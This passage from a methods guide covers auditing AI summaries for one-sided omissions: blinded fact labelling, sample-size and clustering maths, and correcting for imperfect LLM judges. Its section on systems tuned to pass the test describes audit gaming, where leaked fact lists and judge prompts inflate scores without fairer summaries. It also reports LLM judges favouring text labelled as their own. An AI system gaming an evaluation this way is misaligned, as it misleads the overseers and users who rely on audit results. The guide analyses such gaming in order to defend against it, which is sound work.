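Whether a fact supports or undercuts a summary depends on the summary's main claim, and at this stage there are no summaries. The auditor can instead write a test claim for each question, such as "the drug is safe and effective for migraine", and have people label facts as for or against it. Later, someone who hasn't seen the labels records whether each summary supports the claim, opposes it or takes no side. If a summary opposes the claim, the facts that support the claim are the inconvenient ones. Summaries that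 take no side need a separate count.

The facts should come from the sources, even if an expert summary exists. Fox and colleagues checked two sets of clinicians' notes against the consultations and found averages of 10.7 and 7.1 material discrepancies. An auditor who used such notes as the standard would build those errors into the audit.

### Labelling without knowing the system

Medical trials provide good evidence that assessors' expectations affect their judgments. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 47 studies of this effect in *The impact of blinding on trial results*. In the most direct comparisons, which used blinded and unblinded assessments from the same trials, unblinded assessments produced odds ratios about 14% more favourable to the treatment (ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92).

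The effect may be larger when the outcome is a matter of judgment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, though from a single study, and 1.01 for objective and subjective outcomes combined. Deciding whether a fact is important is quite subjective, so blinding is probably worthwhile here, although we can't infer from trials how large the bias would be in an audit.

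Names also influence how language models judge texts. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's texts, and false labels led them to favour texts they took for their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels also shifted scores for research proposals that had scored about the same without labels. Human raters in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) likewise preferred text labelled "Human Generated" even when the label was wrong.

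The auditor should therefore remove system names and distinctive formatting before a person or a model checks the summaries. The checker shouldn't see the direction labels either. Someone who knows the heart attacks are inconvenient might search harder for them or demand a fuller mention than they would for a favourable fact.

At least two people should label every fact independently, using a written rubric and a rule for handling disagreements, and the auditor should publish how often they agreed. Fox and colleagues' two graders disagreed about the severity of 93 of 613 facts, and the researchers used the lower grade each time. Direction labels have no lower grade, so the auditor could leave disputed facts out of the main analysis, then check whether the result changes when they count for one side or the other. If the labellers disagreed about the missing comparison group in study 3 (I5),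 excluding that fact would change summary A's coverage gap only from 0.54 to 0.52.

### How many facts an audit needs

Suppose the auditor wants to be able to tell 50% coverage of favourable facts from 40% coverage of inconvenient ones. The usual targets are 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and a 5% significance level. The number of facts needed in each group is:

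n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Halving the difference to five points roughly quadruples the number.

This formula treats every fact as independent, but facts in the same summary tend to appear or disappear together. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, give a factor for adjusting the sample size when observations come in clusters, as patients do in hospitals:

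Design effect = 1 + (S − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster, and S measures how unevenly the two groups are spread across clusters. They derived the formula for continuous outcomes, so it is an approximation for facts that are either present or absent. If each summary contributed ten facts of only one kind, S would be 10. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9, and the audit would need about 730 facts per group.

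Both kinds of fact are usually available to a summary. If every summary had equal numbers of each available, S would be 0 and the design effect 0.9, which reduces the requirement to about 346 facts per group. This assumes that whatever makes a summary include more facts, such as its length, affects both kinds equally, which isn't true of one-sided summaries. If coverage of the two kinds varies independently across summaries, the design effect returns to 1.9. If summaries that include more favourable facts tend to include fewer inconvenient ones, it could reach 2.9, which would require about 1,115 facts per group. A reasonable starting point is 730, and a small pilot can show whether that is enough.

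With ten facts of each kind per summary, reaching 730 per group takes 73 summaries, ideally each on a different question. If editing an automatically drafted fact list takes an hour per question, the lists alone would take about two working weeks.

The final test also has to allow for clustering. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that doing so tripled the standard error on one reading test that asked several questions about each passage. Miller also recommends running a model several times on each question to average out chance variation in its answers. In one of his examples, though, even unlimited repeats reduce the variance by only two-thirds, and adding more questions is usually a better use of the budget.

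Lowering the temperature setting also makes answers more consistent, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer overgeneralised conclusions at temperature 0, so an auditor who used that setting could clear a system that misleads its ordinary users.

If the tests are independent, an audit of ten fair systems has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can correct for multiple comparisons, calculate power and handle clustered errors.

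### Checking each fact

The checker, usually a language model, should receive the whole summary, because Dejl and colleagues found that comparing facts without their context caused mistakes. It should also receive one specific question, such as whether the summary reports more heart attacks on the drug than on placebo. If the answer is yes, the checker should quote the words that report the fact, so that a person can verify the match quickly.

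A vague sentence in the summary shouldn't count as reporting a specific fact. For example, "As with any drug, side effects are possible" doesn't report that patients had heart attacks. The auditor can test whether the checker is too lenient by adding a few invented facts to the list of facts it looks for and seeing whether it marks them as present. The auditor still needs a separate faithfulness check to see whether the sources support what the summary says.

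### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Even a good checker makes mistakes, so the share of summaries it flags isn't the share that are flawed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It can be written as:

True rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

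Take the single-call judge that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes with planted omissions. It caught 36.9% of flawed notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound ones. If it flagged 10% of the summaries in an audit, the estimate would be:

(10 − 6.2) / (36.9 − 6.2) = 3.8 / 30.7 ≈ 12.4%

In an audit of 1,000 summaries, that means about 124 flawed ones. The judge would flag 46 of them, along with 54 sound summaries, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

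The estimate is also very uncertain. Fox and colleagues measured the two rates on 293 flawed notes and 112 sound ones. With those numbers, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval from 0 to about 26%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of sound notes, because when few summaries are flawed, a slight change in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. With 1,000 sound notes, the interval would narrow to roughly 5% to 20%. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot to decide how many examples of each kind to label.

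That interval treats the summaries as independent. If several summaries answer the same question, the auditor can resample whole questions instead. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly resampled whole papers together with the judge's error rates.

### When the error rates don't carry over

The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the audit as it did in testing. Fox and colleagues' judge made them at different rates. On real notes from commercial AI scribes, it flagged 85.1% of those with a confirmed omission and 44.2% of those with no confirmed error. If it flagged half of a new batch of real notes, the rates from the planted omissions would imply that an impossible 143% of the notes were flawed, while the rates from real notes would imply 14%. Less extreme errors would be harder to notice. An auditor should measure the rates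 on a sample of the summaries being audited.

The rates must also describe the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges monitoring customer-transaction agents, calls its correction only illustrative because it combines a detection rate for types of error with a flag rate for individual turns in a conversation. Likewise, rates for whole summaries can't correct coverage of individual facts.

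When auditing for selective omission, the most dangerous checker error is one that affects one kind of fact more than another. Suppose an unbiased system includes half of the favourable facts and half of the inconvenient ones. The checker detects 95% of the favourable facts that appear but only 75% of the inconvenient ones, perhaps because writers phrase bad news less directly. It will report coverage of 47.5% and 37.5%, a ten-point gap that doesn't exist. A checker can also hide a real gap. If true coverage is 50% for favourable facts and 40% for inconvenient ones, a checker whose only error is to count one in six of the missing inconvenient facts as present will report 50% for both.

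Correcting both groups' figures with the same average error rate can widen a false gap between them. In the first example, the checker recognises 85% of reported facts on average, and dividing both figures by 0.85 increases the false gap from 10 points to nearly 12.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this in real data. Two models answered biology questions, and the first was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge was much worse at grading the first model's answers, and its raw verdicts put that model 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put the first model 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that clearly excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Another method, which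 starts from human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine them, correctly put the first model ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

An auditor should therefore have people check a sample of favourable facts and a sample of inconvenient ones, and report the checker's error rates for each. If the checker does badly on either sample, Fiedler advises weakening the claim. Choosing whichever correction gives the most convenient answer would be a form of selective reporting.

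### Reviewing flags and passes

In the example of 1,000 summaries, the judge passes 900, and about 78 of those are flawed. Reviewers can therefore expect to find eight or nine flawed summaries among 100 random passes and about 46 among all 100 flags. They should have the sources and shouldn't know which summaries the judge flagged.

Checking the summaries the judge passed matters most when it flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* points out that a flag rate of zero puts no upper limit on the true rate without independent human data. If reviewers examine 100 random passes and find no flaws, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of all passes are flawed, provided the reviewers miss nothing.

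### What each method contributes

Few auditors will have the access to use every method:

| Method | Detects | Misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and citation checks | Unsupported claims; some lost qualifiers | Missing findings and sources | Summary and cited sources |
| Citations made compared with those possible | Sources that many summaries neglect | Findings dropped from cited sources | Many summaries; source pool |
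| Search logs | Sources found but not used | Sources never found | System's logs |
| Independent search | Sources the system didn't cite | Sources this search also misses | Search tools; reference list |
| Comparison of several systems' answers | Facts that only some systems report | Facts that all of them omit | Other systems' answers |
| Asking a judge what is missing | Large gaps in short texts | Most single missing facts | Summary and sources |
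| Coverage of a reference fact list | Missing facts | Direction; prominence | Summary and source pool |
| Coverage gap | Omissions that lean one way | Prominence; cause of the lean | Fact list with direction labels; many summaries |
| Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity | Neglected groups of sources | Bad news dropped from a source that was used | Summaries; sources grouped by side |
| Likelihood scoring and source removal | Whether the text depends on a fact or source | Reworded, repeated or memorised facts | Token probabilities; sometimes the original model |
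| Reversal test | Whether direction affects inclusion | Failures to find a source | Ability to supply edited sources |
| Expert review | Importance; misleading wording | Many omissions, especially without the sources | Experts' time; summary and sources |

An outsider with only the summaries and a good library can still measure coverage and the coverage gap. If the system accepts uploaded documents, the most useful test to add is the reversal test, because it controls for other differences between facts, such as their position in the source.

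### Systems tuned to pass the test

Once developers know how an audit works, they can improve a system's score without making its summaries fairer. *Insider Knowledge* tested how much they could gain, using a system that draws up a list of facts and then writes a report to cover them. When the researchers gave it the evaluators' list, the share of listed facts it covered rose by 44% to 59%. When it could also filter its sentences with the judge's prompts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. The researchers compared two of its reports on one topic, one written with this inside knowledge and one without, and couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts.

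Developers can also cause this problem by accident. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) simulated search systems that used an LLM evaluator to rank their results. When the same evaluator then scored these systems, it inflated their scores, and its ranking of the best systems no longer matched human rankings.

The auditor should keep the fact lists and prompts private, and use a judge that the developer hasn't built into the system. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to challenge a mistake in the list, so the auditor could publish each list after the audit and write new questions for the next one. *Insider Knowledge* recommends platforms where others can run experiments on hidden test data.

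Secrecy won't stop a developer from targeting the coverage gap itself. Summary A reports eight favourable facts and one inconvenient one. Adding four more inconvenient facts in a closing sentence would reduce its gap from 0.54 to 0.04, although its opening would still call the drug safe. Cutting seven favourable facts instead would leave one of each kind and a gap of −0.04. The auditor should therefore always publish both coverage rates and the summary's length alongside the gap. A longer list of facts isn't necessarily cheating, since readers may want one, but it can make the most important finding harder to notice.

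### Prominence and wording

A simple way to check prominence is to record where each kind of fact appears. In summary B, the favourable facts have an average position of 3.8 among the nine claims, and the inconvenient ones 6.5. Some of that difference arises because the summary covers the studies in order, so the auditor should compare the summary's order with that of the sources. The auditor can also record whether each critical fact appears in the opening lines and whether it has its own sentence.

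The evidence for such checks is limited. Fox and colleagues' methods couldn't reliably flag facts that remained only as a restatement elsewhere in a note. The restatement was under a different heading in 55 of 61 such cases, but in 37 of the 61 it was still in the assessment and plan, where a doctor who read the whole note would find it. Nobody has established how far down a summary a fact can appear before readers miss it.

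To check the wording, a reviewer can compare each reported fact with its source and record whether the summary has kept the size of the effect, the comparison and the degree of certainty. For example, "Some patients had heart problems" is much weaker than "more heart attacks than on placebo". The reviewer should also check whether the summary has made favourable facts stronger than they are in the source. Even clinicians sometimes strengthen what was said. In one of the notes that Fox and colleagues examined, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. People should do this grading for now, because the pipeline's distinction between fully and partly reported facts was unreliable on new data.

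Finally, a reviewer should check whether the main claim is consistent with the facts below it. Summary B has almost no coverage gap, but it calls the drug "effective and safe" and then reports that the largest trial found no reduction in migraine days and more heart attacks. A caveat added only to pass an audit would contradict the main claim in the same way.
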